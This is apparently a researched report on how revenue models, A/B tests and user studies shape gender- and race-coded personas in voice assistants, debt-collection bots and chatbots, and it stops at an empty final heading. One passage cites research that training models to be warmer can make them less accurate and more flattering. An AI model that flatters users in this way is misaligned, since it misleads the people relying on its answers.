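# How commercial incentives shape stereotyped behaviour in AI products

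## What is a stereotyped AI product, and how does it earn money?

Companies that sell voice assistants, customer-service bots and companion apps (chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play) decide how those products sound, look and behave. Many of these decisions, such as the choice of voice for a telephone bot, draw on stereotypes about gender, race, nationality or age.

*Does Bot Gender Matter* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how voices are chosen at a large Chinese supplier of bots that call people about overdue credit-card debt. A designer from the supplier first works out a script with the client. The bot introduces itself, checks who has answered, states the sum owed, warns about fees and credit history, and asks whether the person will pay. Someone then picks a voice from the supplier's range, which includes male and female voices in several styles. Some of the female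 voices are "sweet and gentle". The choice of gender may depend on the designer's own preference or the client's line of business, and some clients try both early on. The supplier and its clients then track how many debtors promise to repay.

An AI product's persona is the character it presents, including its name, appearance, voice and manner of speaking. The product's design is stereotyped if any of these relies on a fixed belief about a demographic group, such as the belief that women soothe people. The motive can vary, since a firm might choose a soothing female voice for profit, out of habit, or because it was the clearest recording available. A persona is gender-coded or race-coded if its maker uses a label, or cues such as pitch and accent, to make people perceive it as belonging to a gender or race. Personas can be coded by nationality and class in the same way. Star-Advertiser's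 *Seeking a choice of voices in conversational computing* asks whether people associate the voice of an English butler with a helpful and intelligent person. The default, which is the setting a user gets without choosing, matters a lot, and the best-known voice assistants all launched with female-sounding default voices.

Two other problems are often given the same name. A product can treat users differently according to their apparent group, even if it has no persona. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* cites a 2019 test in which common speech-recognition systems were 16 percentage points less accurate for Black speakers than for white speakers. Researchers usually find such gaps through an audit, a systematic outside test of how a product or model treats or portrays different groups. A language model can also repeat stereotypes in its text, for example by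 making every nurse in its stories a woman. That may cause representational harm, the harm of portraying a group in a demeaning or narrow way, even if no user gets worse service.

The rest of this report focuses mainly on the persona because it is the part that companies choose most openly. The report also covers unequal treatment and stereotyped text where commercial feedback produces them, which might happen when developers adjust a model to give answers that people rate highly (preference training).

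Gendered personas can arise without commercial incentives. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe the design of an AI facilitator for an event platform. The team chose a male voice, and a faculty member later asked whether it could offer a female one. With a simple voice switch, organisers would have been choosing between two identical agents on gender alone. The team instead proposed a second character with its own personality, but then saw that if the female character was warmer and more deferential, the stereotype would move from the voice into the behaviour. Brennan and Cheong cite research suggesting that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more inclined to flatter, so users of the female agent could get worse answers. In this account, the male voice came from ordinary design work and the idea of a female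 one from the faculty member's question, and sales played no part in either.

### Why people respond to a machine's apparent gender

A debtor who realises that the caller is a bot has no reason to judge it kind or stern by its apparent sex. Stereotyped design makes commercial sense only if people respond as if they had such a reason.

The classic evidence comes from the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues in the 1990s. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use computers that spoke, and removed every suggestion of gender except the voice. They tested three gender stereotypes and found all three. For example, participants rated a female-voiced tutor as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced tutor as more knowledgeable about computers and technology. The general claim that people apply to machines the social rules they apply to each other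 is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people do this mindlessly. On their account, a female voice triggers habits formed with people, without anyone having to believe that the machine is a woman.

Researchers disagree about how well the CASA theory has aged. Its founding experiment tested politeness. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching, and the students then rated it on either the same machine or an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5), much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. The groups had about ten people each. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found ratings of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar suggests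 that the effect holds only for technology that still feels new. If so, it would fade for chatbots too.

The participants' age may also explain Heyselaar's failed replication. They were 23 on average, and a later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. It is hard to separate the effect of the user's age from that of the technology's age. The politeness experiment also deliberately removed human cues. The computer had no voice or face and never called itself "I". A phone bot with a gentle voice is close to the opposite, so the failed replication is weaker evidence about phone bots than it first appears. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) takes roughly this position in its review of the theory, concluding that the core assumption remains valid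 but may have limits for desktop computers.

The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 146 studies that paired people with either a machine or a human who performed the task equally well. People were less generous to machines, felt less moral obligation towards them, and rated them as less likeable and less competent. But trust, self-disclosure, satisfaction and the intention to interact again were about the same on average, though the evidence for no difference in self-reported trust was ambiguous. These results count against the strong version of CASA, but they are convenient for business, since a firm doesn't need customers to feel obliged to a machine if they trust it and come back. The meta-analysis compared machines with humans, so it doesn't show that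 a stereotyped persona increases trust or return visits, and many of its results varied widely between studies.

A company can't avoid gender stereotyping by leaving out gender cues. Users still assign chatbots a gender, often male where technical competence and authority are prominent, according to research cited in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026). *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) also describes a tendency to read gender-neutral chatbots as male, though the chatbot's role can weaken this tendency.

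### Warmth and competence

Once people have placed a voice in a group, they may apply their stereotypes of that group to the speaker. Psychologists commonly sort the content of stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is whether members of the group seem friendly and well-meaning, and competence is whether they seem able to carry out their intentions. Susan Fiske and her colleagues built the stereotype content model on these dimensions, and much of the model's interest is in stereotypes that are high on one and low on the other. Old people are often stereotyped as kind but not very capable, and rich people as capable but not very kind.

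Marketing researchers have applied the scheme to machines. Miederer (2026), for example, applies it to automated customer service in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*. Studies of gender usually find that masculine agents seem more competent and feminine ones warmer, according to the summary of earlier work in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023). *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender*, a study of automated follow-up calls to new mothers in China, describes the same split and adds that listeners tend to link male voices with trustworthiness.

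This makes a stereotype a useful shortcut. A designer who wants a bot to seem kind can rewrite the script, but selecting a woman's voice from a menu is quicker. For debt calls, for example, Guo and colleagues expect a male voice to suggest dominance and make an already defensive debtor more guarded, and a female voice to suggest warmth and lower the tension.

The shortcut can make a persona less effective when its role doesn't match the one people expect of its apparent group. A persona that does match has stereotype congruence. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a set of large experiments with AI-generated voices arguing about politics, found that male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female-coded voices were less persuasive when they expressed views at odds with gender stereotypes.

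### Where the money comes from

Whether any of this matters to a company depends on how it gets paid. AI products with personas earn money in five main ways, and each makes the firm care about a different metric. Many firms combine several.

| Revenue model | Who pays | What the firm watches |
|---|---|---|
| Device ecosystem | Buyers of a phone or speaker, who may go on to buy services through it | Units sold, devices in active use, later purchases per household |
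| Subscription | The user, monthly or yearly | Free users who start paying, subscribers who cancel |
| In-app purchase | Users who buy extras, often a small share of the total | Share of users who pay, average spending per user |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Daily users, minutes of use, advertisements seen |
| Business customers | A company that deploys the bot, per call, per minute or per result | Calls completed, problems solved without staff, sales or promises to pay |

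Several of these are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product, such as messages, minutes or return visits. Advertising revenue depends on them directly. Subscription revenue depends on them less directly, because a person who stops opening an app will probably cancel it. Warmth is probably worth most under these business models, and makers of companion apps probably have the strongest reason to supply it, because company is what they sell. A business that charges a fee for each billing problem its bot resolves has more reason to make the bot seem competent.

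The business models also differ in how easily a firm can measure the voice's effect on revenue. A debt-collection firm can change its bot's voice on Monday and count by Friday how many people promised to pay. People choose a phone for its camera, its price, or because they already own the charger, so the assistant's voice would have to change sales a lot for the effect to be visible. The commercial explanation should therefore be easiest to confirm for business bots that few people think about, and hardest for the assistants built into phones and speakers, which have drawn most of the public criticism.

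It also matters whether the person who hears the voice is the one who pays. Economists use the term customer discrimination for unequal treatment that a firm adopts because its customers favour or avoid a group, as when a restaurant hires only young waitresses because diners prefer them. A subscription app with a flirtatious female persona fits that pattern fairly well, but debt collection doesn't, because the customer is the lender and the debtor never asked for the call. The lender uses the voice to get the debtor to pay, so the debtor's satisfaction matters only as far as it leads to payment.

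### Four links from stereotype to profit

To say that money explains a stereotyped design is to make four claims at once:

1. Users respond to the stereotype.
2. Their response changes what the firm earns.
3. The firm observes the change.
4. The firm acts on it, by adopting the design or by keeping it.

If one of these fails, some other cause has to carry at least part of the explanation.

In *I'm Sorry. Now Pay Me* (2025), Salient, which sells AI for loan servicing, reports what it calls an A/B test, the industry's term for an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Salient tried five voices on 6,600 debt collection calls with the same script. A slightly apologetic woman's voice, apparently in her mid-twenties, performed best, with 22% higher payment completion and 17% fewer hang-ups. This is evidence about users' response, revenue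 and the firm's knowledge of both, but the report is also marketing. The voices varied by gender, perceived age and three tones, and Salient tested only five of the twelve possible combinations, so the test can't isolate the effect of each feature, and the apologetic tone may have mattered more than the gender.

In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised field experiments covering 123,946 automated calls and found that no voice was best everywhere. Perceived age had no overall effect, and gender mattered only in combination with emotional tone. A coquettish tone, among the most stereotyped options, did worse than a gentle or a stern one.

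The link between response and revenue is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues measured promises to repay and had no data on repayment, though the client companies told them that promises were a good guide to repayment. Most of the numbers in the table above are similarly indirect measures of revenue. A firm that optimises minutes of use or promises is assuming that increasing them will bring in more money.

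Evidence that firms act on what they learn is the scarcest. Salient doesn't say that its clients switched to the winning voice. Guo and colleagues thought a bot's past results might have influenced which gender a client used next, and adjusted their statistics for it, but their interviewees cited the designer's preference and the nature of the business. Outsiders can rarely check. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave*, point out that Apple, Amazon and Google don't release their customers' conversations with their assistants, so researchers can't see how people talk to them, let alone what the companies conclude from it.

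A firm can also act on an untested belief about what sells. Its motive is then commercial, but the belief may simply be the designer's own stereotype, justified with a business reason. Guo and colleagues raise this doubt about female bots in general, suggesting that the habit of using them might improve performance or might only perpetuate a myth about gender. Market feedback can also come later and lead a firm to keep a voice that someone first chose for different reasons.

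## Why did the first voice assistants sound like women?

Apple launched Siri in 2011. Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014, and Google Assistant in 2016. In the United States, all four launched with a woman's voice, and for years Alexa and Cortana had no other. Smaller products were similar. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice.

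### What the companies said

Microsoft gave the plainest reason in 2017, when a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for building a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant" (quoted in Blakemore, 2024, *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*). In CTV News' *Why do popular digital assistants default to female voices?* (2019), Microsoft said it had thought "long and hard" about gender and seen trade-offs either way, but found a "certain warmth" in the female voice that people associate with helpfulness. Deborah Harrison, who worked on Cortana's scripts, said only that "at that time" people were responding better to female voices (NHPR, 2018, *The Push For A Gender-Neutral Siri*).

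Amazon also cited customer preference. Daniel Rausch, who ran its smart-home business, said in 2018 that the company's research had found a woman's voice more "sympathetic" and better received. A spokesperson added that Alexa's voice had done best after many trials, according to *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference for Female Gendered Voice Assistants* (2019). Miriam Daniel, an Amazon vice president, gave the fullest account. She told WomenLoveTech that many customers in the tests preferred the voice Amazon chose and described it as helpful, resourceful, kind and compassionate. Daniel said that many women on the Alexa team had these qualities too, and that Amazon wanted Alexa to be a friend, companion, colleague and family member.

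But customers didn't have the final say. The journalist Brad Stone, who wrote a book about Amazon, told WBUR (2021) that its founder, Jeff Bezos, micromanaged the choice of voice. Bezos approved it after a months-long review, according to *Alexa's Original Human Voice Actor Uncovered in New Book* (2021). Alex Spinelli, who ran the team behind Alexa's software, told NHPR that the idea was simply to build the computer from *Star Trek*, which had a woman's voice. These accounts could all be true. Perhaps the tests narrowed the options and Bezos, with *Star Trek* in mind, chose from those that remained. If so, the tests explain less than Amazon's statements suggest.

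Google's reason was technical. Product manager Brant Ward said in Business Insider's *A UN study suggested it's sexist for voice assistants like Siri* that Google had wanted a male voice at launch, but "the guidance was the technology performed better for a female voice". Apple has said the least, declining to explain Siri's voice to either CTV News or Business Insider. Dag Kittlaus, one of Siri's founders, has said that Siri was "genderless from the beginning" and had male and female defaults in different countries.

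None of these statements gives the number of people tested, the voices they heard or the size of the preference, and no company appears to have published its research. Most of the statements also date from years after the launch, when critics were already asking about sexism. They describe only what people liked, which is the first of the four links between a stereotype and profit. Before Alexa went on sale, Amazon could find out which voice people thought friendliest, but not which would sell more speakers. A commercial motive is plausible for both Amazon and Microsoft, but at launch they would have been guessing about the effect on sales.

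### UNESCO's criticism

The main early criticism came in May 2019, when UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could* with the German government and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance that promotes women's participation in technology. The title was Siri's stock reply to a sexual insult. UNESCO argued that obliging machines with women's voices teach people to expect obedience from women.

Blakemore recounts UNESCO's finding that companies justified female voices by saying customers trust and prefer them. UNESCO itself put more weight on who builds the products. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* summarises its answer as the near absence of women from the technical teams. UNESCO recommended that companies hire and promote more women and stop making assistants female by default. Amazon and Apple didn't respond to questions about the report and Microsoft declined to comment, according to TechRadar's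 *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*. Google replied that it had ten voices in the US, and that new Google Home speakers were equally likely to start with a traditionally male-sounding or female-sounding one. Ward's technical explanation appeared four months later.

### Testing the explanations

The companies and their critics have offered at least five explanations, and each predicts something about which products should sound female.

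| Explanation | Who proposed it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers preferred female voices | Amazon, Microsoft | Rival companies choose the same gender in the same country |
| Speech technology worked better for female voices | Google | Male voices become equally common once the technology improves |
| Women had long done this kind of work | Journalists and academics | Assistants sound female, but machines in other roles may not |
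| Science fiction supplied the model | A former Alexa manager | Products resemble particular fictional machines |
| Men dominated the design teams | UNESCO | A company's assistants sound female everywhere |

The most useful evidence comes from outside the United States. CTV News reported in 2019 that Siri's default voice was male in British English, French and Arabic, and TechCentral also lists Dutch. Google Assistant offered only a male voice in Italian and Korean until September 2019.

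Apple and Amazon sold to the same British public, but Apple gave it a male Siri and Amazon gave it a female Alexa. If both companies tested voices in Britain, either their tests gave different results or something other than customer research determined the choice of voice.

People often say they prefer female voices. In a survey by Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, 66% of people who used voice assistants wanted a female voice, 10% wanted a male one, and 21% didn't mind. In 2016, 42% had wanted a female voice, but that figure covers people who were merely interested in assistants, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, we would expect such a rise if people come to like the voice they're used to, and a rise after the assistants launched can't explain why they were given female voices in the first place.

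It's also hard to separate customers' preferences from the quality of the technology. *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference* describes a test in which 240 people rated four voices, one human and one synthetic for each gender. They rated the synthetic female voice 12.5% higher than the synthetic male one. They rated the human male voice 2.3% higher than the human female one, but that difference was within the margin of error. One voice of each kind is very little evidence, but the listeners may have disliked a poor imitation of a man more than they disliked men's voices. Amazon's testers might have done the same, in which case Amazon's explanation and Google's would partly be the same.

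Some people trace the preference for female voices to infancy. Clifford Nass, whose experiments on talking computers appear in the previous section, argued that human brains have developed to like female voices, and that foetuses react to their mother's voice but not their father's. Cafébabel's *GPS* reports this argument but questions it, because Siri had a male voice in France and Britain. Kate Devlin, a specialist in social and cultural AI at King's College London, told DW's *Sexy Siri, you made a fool of everyone* (2019) that babies do prefer female voices at first, but that there is no evidence of this lasting beyond about eight months. In any case, a baby's attachment to its mother's voice is a poor guide to which strangers' voices an adult would like.

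Nass is also the source of a much-repeated story that German drivers refused to take directions from a woman's voice in their BMWs. Retellings differ on whether BMW only received complaints or had to recall the system, and the story is too thinly sourced to count as evidence. By contrast, in a survey of German satnav users cited by Cafébabel, 46% preferred a female voice and 9% insisted on a male one.

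Early assistants spoke by joining snippets of recorded speech into words and sentences, and Amazon says Alexa worked this way. The method needed a huge database of recordings from a voice actor, as 9to5Google notes, so adding a second voice meant a great deal of new recording. This explains why a company might launch with one voice, but not why the voice was a woman's.

Ward gave two reasons why the first voice assistants sounded like women. Early systems reproduced a limited range of frequencies, which made higher-pitched voices easier to understand, and over time the technology became tuned to female voices. Devlin denies that female voices are easier to hear, but Devlin was discussing voices in general and Ward was discussing old synthesisers, so both may be right. If engineers tuned their systems to female voices because earlier products had used them, the technical limit in Ward's second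 reason was partly a result of older choices about gender.

The technical limit wasn't absolute, because Apple sold a male-voiced Siri in Britain five years before Google Assistant existed. Google's female default also outlasted the limit. In 2017 Google began using WaveNet, a neural network that generates the sound wave itself, for its American English voices. Yet the following spring the assistant still had a female voice by default, and users who wanted a male one had to switch to "Voice 2", according to *Google Assistant Rolls Out Six New Voices* (2018). Technology is a reasonable explanation for Google's launch voice, but a weak one for the default a year and a half later.

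Women have long outnumbered men as secretaries and office assistants, and The Week's *Why do all our virtual assistants sound female?* suggests that developers may have copied this pattern without noticing. Telephone operators are another common comparison. In Microsoft's case the copying was partly deliberate, since Microsoft (2014) described modelling Cortana on human personal assistants, who had to anticipate their employers' needs. Microsoft doesn't say there that this determined Cortana's gender, but a company imitating a job done mostly by women could easily end up choosing a female voice.

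This explanation can also account for some of the male voices. Justine Cassell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested to NHPR that Apple gave Siri a man's voice in Britain to evoke the "always helpful, always present valet". IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was an expert rather than a helper, and it also had a male voice. Nass had written that male voices were more likely to command authority.

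A stereotype can be found to explain almost any outcome. If Siri's British voice had been female, someone could have attributed it to the image of the housemaid. Apple has never confirmed the theory that the voice was male because of the image of the valet, and that theory doesn't explain Siri's voice in Arabic or Dutch. Watson's male voice also has a simpler explanation. IBM named the system after Thomas J. Watson, who ran the company for four decades, so a woman's voice would have been an odd fit.

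**Science fiction.** Spinelli, who worked on Alexa, named the *Star Trek* computer as the model, so this explanation at least has direct testimony behind it. Cortana was named after a female AI character in the *Halo* video games, as NZ Herald notes, so Microsoft had to some extent settled the gender when it picked the name. Science fiction also offered a male model in HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and one industry analyst thinks many more machines would have male voices if it weren't for HAL. None of this accounts for Siri or Google Assistant, or explains why the *Star Trek* computer was made female and HAL male.

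**Design teams.** Built In's *Hey Siri, Do AI Voice Assistants Reinforce Gender Bias?* cites the usual statistic that 12% of AI researchers were women in 2018. But this describes researchers across the field, and product managers and executives often choose the voices. Marie Claire's *Meet the Women Behind Amazon's Alexa* credits the product's success to Toni Reid and a "female-driven team", and two of the people who defended female voices in public, Daniel and Harrison, are women. Male executives were still involved, since Bezos approved Alexa's voice. The make-up of the teams may explain why so few people objected to a female default, but it can't explain why Apple gave British customers a male voice, since its workforce was presumably no less male when it did so.

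None of the five explanations fits all four products. The belief that customers wanted warmth probably mattered a lot for Alexa and Cortana, as did *Star Trek* for Alexa and *Halo* for Cortana. The best-supported explanation for Google Assistant's voice is technical, and nobody outside Apple knows why Siri's was chosen.

Companies also didn't always respond quickly to customer demand. In 2015 a Microsoft engineering director promised a male version of Cortana, telling Gizmodo, "If you want a dude, we're doing it" (*The Next Cortana Won't Just be a Sexy Lady*). Microsoft didn't announce the male voice until 2019, and a vice president said users had asked for it a lot.

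### Which voices assistants use now

Siri no longer has a female default in English. Since 2021, Apple has asked people to choose a voice when they set up a device, without labelling any of the voices male or female (Silicon UK, *Apple's Siri No Longer Uses Female Voice By Default*). The newest options are more about how Siri speaks than about gender. *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options* (Mayo, 2026) describes controls for the voice's pace and expressivity, and *How to change Siri's voice* (Godwin, 2026) notes that the more expressive voice works only on the latest hardware.

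The chatbots that now compete with these assistants have been less consistent about the gender of their voices. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's voice feature in 2023 with five voices, including Ember and Juniper, and had users pick one. In July 2024, Google replaced Gemini's only voice, which was male, with a female one and gave users no way to switch back, according to Android Authority's *Google Gemini tries out a second voice* (2024). The article's subtitle was a joke that Gemini suddenly sounded "so much more compassionate".

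Alexa has changed least. Its default voice is still female, even in Alexa+, the version built on large language models that Amazon began releasing in March 2025. Alexa+ has eight voices, which Amazon sorts into feminine and masculine and describes with words such as "upbeat" and "grounded". Users can set its personality separately from its voice, so a masculine voice needn't come with a brisker manner. According to a columnist for ArcaMax, the default appears to be "Feminine 1, upbeat", which the columnist found faster and perkier than the old Alexa.

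Most of the people the columnist had talked to wanted the old voice back. Amazon still offers an enhanced version of it, called "Feminine 2, relaxed", and the reviewer in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* returned to the original after trying a peppier voice that his wife disliked. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that Amazon has a commercial reason to keep a female voice because customers are used to it after ten years. That reason has little to do with why Amazon first chose it.

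## Do users prefer assistants that fit a stereotype?

Amazon and Microsoft both said that people liked their assistants' female voices, but neither published its tests. Academic researchers have since run similar tests, usually by giving people assistants that differ, as far as possible, only in apparent gender or race. Many of these researchers expect stereotype congruence, meaning that people prefer a persona whose apparent group fits the stereotype of its job. Grassini and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which people thought better of a robot if its voice and name suited the gender they associated with its work, such as healthcare or security.

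The experiments support only part of this expectation. People readily apply stereotypes to machines, but they often trust a stereotyped assistant no more than any other. In an experiment on race, participants preferred the bot that went against the stereotype.

### Sounding warm and being trusted

Microsoft's explanation of Cortana's voice paired "supportive" with "trustworthy", as if a voice that suggested one would also suggest the other. In *Female by Default?*, Tolmeijer, Zierau and colleagues (2021) measured the two kinds of judgement separately. Their online experiment had 234 participants and used five voices: a high and a low female voice, a high and a low male voice, and one designed to sound gender-ambiguous, which they made by lowering one of Google's synthetic voices by three semitones. They accepted the ambiguous voice based on a rating of 58% male and 42% female, according to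 De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) in *Hearing Ambiguity*.

Naim Zierau, one of the researchers, told Blakemore that participants used the voices to book a flight or take a financial survey. They decided on a voice's gender at once, and kept assigning one to the ambiguous voice even though they could have said they were undecided. They were more likely to call female-coded voices "delicate" and "empathetic" and male-coded ones "dominant". But their trust in the ambiguous voice didn't differ significantly from their trust in the gendered ones.

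The result suggests that a voice can sound more empathetic without people trusting it much more, though an experiment of this size could miss a small difference in trust.

Sylvie Borau and three colleagues have another explanation for the appeal of female bots, which is that people see them as more human. In The Conversation's *Why is AI mostly female?*, they describe five studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. For the blunter measures, participants showed how "evolved" a male or female bot seemed by moving a slider along the picture of evolution from ape to modern human, or along a version that ran from robot to human. Subtler measures included asking which emotions a bot had and testing whether people associated female bots with the idea of "human" more strongly than they did male bots.

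Female bots seemed more human than male bots on all the blunt measures, most of the subtler ones and the association test. Male bots seemed more human only on negative traits. In a health setting, people also expected a female bot to treat them more as individuals, which made them more favourable towards using AI.

If Borau and colleagues are right, a female voice could help even in a job that nobody thinks of as women's work, because machines seem to lack warmth and feeling, and people credit women with more of both. This explanation would fit a general-purpose assistant like Alexa better than the congruence theory does, since an assistant that sets timers, plays music and reads out football scores has no single role for its voice to match.

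Deng, Zhang and Guo (2024), in *Do People Trust Female more than Male as a Voice Assistant?*, found something similar when they gave 120 people health information in either a male or a female voice. The female voice seemed more human, which made the information seem more credible. This doesn't show that the female voice was more credible overall, because a male voice could gain as much credibility in some other way, such as by seeming expert. Both teams also measured opinions of a machine without requiring anyone to act on its advice.

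### Medical advice

The best evidence that people trust female voices more is a study by Kylie Goodman and Christopher Mayhorn (2023) at North Carolina State University. They had computer-generated voices give advice about medication and kept the apparent reliability of the advice the same. People rated the female voices as more benevolent and trusted them more. Mayhorn linked this to the "women-are-wonderful effect", a common bias towards seeing women as kinder than men.

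The voice's perceived gender seems to have mattered more than its pitch. The systematic review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* covers two studies of machines giving health advice, one on medication and one on mental wellness. Neither study reported a significant effect of acoustic features on trustworthiness, but according to the review, both used few voices.

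Goodman (2024) then ran a larger test for a doctoral dissertation, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, and expected participants to favour female voices again. Goodman recruited 77 people aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over. Each heard four assistants, a younger and an older voice of each gender, give equivalent guidance on whether a set of symptoms called for immediate care, an appointment or treatment at home.

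This time the younger male voice scored highest for trust, averaging 3.29 out of 5, against 3.24 for the older female voice, 3.19 for the younger female voice and 3.18 for the older male voice. Its lead over the last two was statistically significant, but the choice of voice explained only 2% of the variation in trust. The study was also a weaker test of age than Goodman intended, because listeners guessed that the "older" man was about 43 and the "older" woman about 39.

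Earlier experiments on diabetes advice, which Goodman reviews, had different results again. People trusted male agents more when the agent was a picture with written advice, and a young woman more when the agent was only a voice. A product team that had read only one of these four experiments could have felt certain about which gender to use, when another of the four could have made it just as certain of the opposite.

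How similar people felt a voice was to themselves predicted trust more consistently in Goodman's experiment. Sharing the voice's actual gender and age group didn't predict trust, so a company that gave young men a young man's voice, for example, would be relying on a match that made no measurable difference.

### Black, Asian and white sales bots

Most of this research is about gender, but *I'm Only Human?* (Davis, Olsen and colleagues, 2023) examined race. Participants negotiated with a bot to get the best price they could for a three-night stay in New York City. The bot represented the owner of a short-term rental and worked the same way for everyone, but its cartoon avatar came in three colour schemes that suggested a Black, an Asian or a white character.

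Gies College of Business' *Gies research reveals AI chatbots influence racial stereotypes* (2023) reports that researchers measured participants' racial stereotypes before they negotiated with a bot, then asked for their opinion of the bot afterwards. Before the negotiation, participants tended to stereotype Black people as less competent than Asian or white people, as earlier research on people had found. Their opinions of the bots reversed this pattern. Participants who had negotiated with the Black bot gave the highest ratings for competence, warmth and humanness, and were the most satisfied.

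"We had predicted the opposite, because our predictions were based on humans," co-author Vanessa Perry said in GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023). The team attributes the result to expectancy violation, in which people may judge someone who defies a low expectation more favourably than they would judge anyone else. Perry noted that it is still fairly rare for Black men to negotiate for corporations. The bot also represented a property owner, which may have especially impressed participants who thought Black people were less likely to own property.

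Davis and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and there are others. Participants had just answered questions about racial stereotypes, so some may have rated the Black bot generously to avoid seeming prejudiced. Negotiating behaviour is less open to this bias than ratings are, but the team reports only "some evidence" that participants behaved more favourably. Satisfaction is also an awkward measure of a sales bot's success, because a guest who negotiates a lower price may be happier with the bot than the owner of the flat is.

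Even so, the result is a problem for the simple version of stereotype congruence. A firm that chose its avatar by surveying customers' racial stereotypes would have rejected the one its customers went on to rate highest. But the Black bot may still have been stereotyped. If the team is right, it did well because people expected little of it, and a firm that picked a Black avatar for that reason would still be exploiting the stereotype. The advantage should also shrink as Black avatars become common. The study used a cartoon in one short negotiation, so it can't show how people treat a race-coded persona they talk to for months. Interviews with users of companion apps are better suited to studying that.

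### Voices that sound neither male nor female

Tolmeijer and colleagues thought their result made ambiguous voices commercially promising, since such voices didn't seem to reduce trust. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) is much less encouraging. It reports five experiments with 3,684 adults, all preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. Participants heard narrators describe products and rated the products lower when they couldn't easily tell whether the narrator was a man or a woman. The voices made participants uneasy, and this unease lowered their opinion of the products.

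This sample was more than fifteen times as large, so smaller effects could be detected. The experiments also measured different things, and people may well trust an ambiguous assistant to book a flight while feeling slightly less keen on a kettle it describes. The researchers found that unfamiliarity best explained the unease, and they expect it to fade as people hear more such voices. The first companies to use these voices would therefore be at the greatest disadvantage.

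It isn't clear how often listeners experience a voice as ambiguous. UXmatters' *The Sound of Silence* (2018) describes a designer who made a voice meant to be genderless, but the client kept referring to it in feminine terms. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, a study with 318 participants, the nonbinary voice leaned male. *Trust in gendered voice assistants* points out that listeners can hear the same voice as a man's when it discusses one topic and a woman's when it discusses another. In theory, such a voice would always match its role, so people should trust it in every role, but the unease described above would reduce that trust.

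Ambiguous voices also vary widely in how much people trust them. De Cet and colleagues played six of them to 222 people in Britain, with equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people. Average trust ranged from 3.72 to 5.34 on a seven-point scale. The choice of voice explained about 21% of the variation in trust, and the listener's gender about 2%. The most trusted voice, Fable, was the only one with a British accent.

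Sam, which another team had developed with non-binary and transgender people, was the least trusted of the six ambiguous voices tested in Britain. In that team's survey of 1,010 people, non-binary respondents had rated Sam highly for trust and intelligence compared with a masculine and a feminine voice. Across all six voices, non-binary listeners in Britain gave lower trust ratings than men and women did. Perhaps they noticed faults that other people missed, or perhaps they had more reason to mind a voice that was meant to represent them but didn't.

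### Warmth without a woman's voice

A company can make an assistant warmer by changing what it does rather than who it seems to be. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) built two versions of NAVI, a text chatbot with a robot icon that guided people across a map to an embassy. Both gave the same route, but one was polite and encouraging and occasionally mentioned a landmark, while the other was brief and stuck to the task. The friendly version was used by 155 people and the direct one by 157, while 158 followed a plain list of instructions with no chatbot.

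The friendly version scored about six points higher on a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133 (101.9 against 95.9), a small-to-moderate effect. Its users were also more likely to find the embassy (76% against 62%). Encouragement may have kept them going, though the chatty remarks mean the versions differed in slightly more than tone. People with the plain list did best, which suggests that the assistant didn't need any personality for this task.

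Derner and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of a chatbot's style depended on the user's gender. They found some differences when they looked at men and women separately, but treated these as leads for further research. They warn against personalising chatbots by gender, though it would be easy to do and many designers will have heard that women want rapport from technology and men want efficiency.

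Behaviour also had clear effects in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*. Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang had 40 people shop with a mock smart speaker that made mistakes and then either apologised or offered compensation. An apology made the assistant seem warmer. Compensation made it seem more competent and left people more satisfied with how it had put things right.

The voice still mattered for men, who reacted more socially to an apologetic assistant if it sounded feminine than if it sounded masculine. They also interrupted the assistant more often than women did, whatever its apparent gender. Forty people is a small sample for an experiment with three voices, two ways of handling errors and two participant genders, so the finding about men needs to be replicated. But this is one of the few experiments in the field that recorded how people behaved towards the assistant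 as well as what they thought of it.

### Why the results conflict

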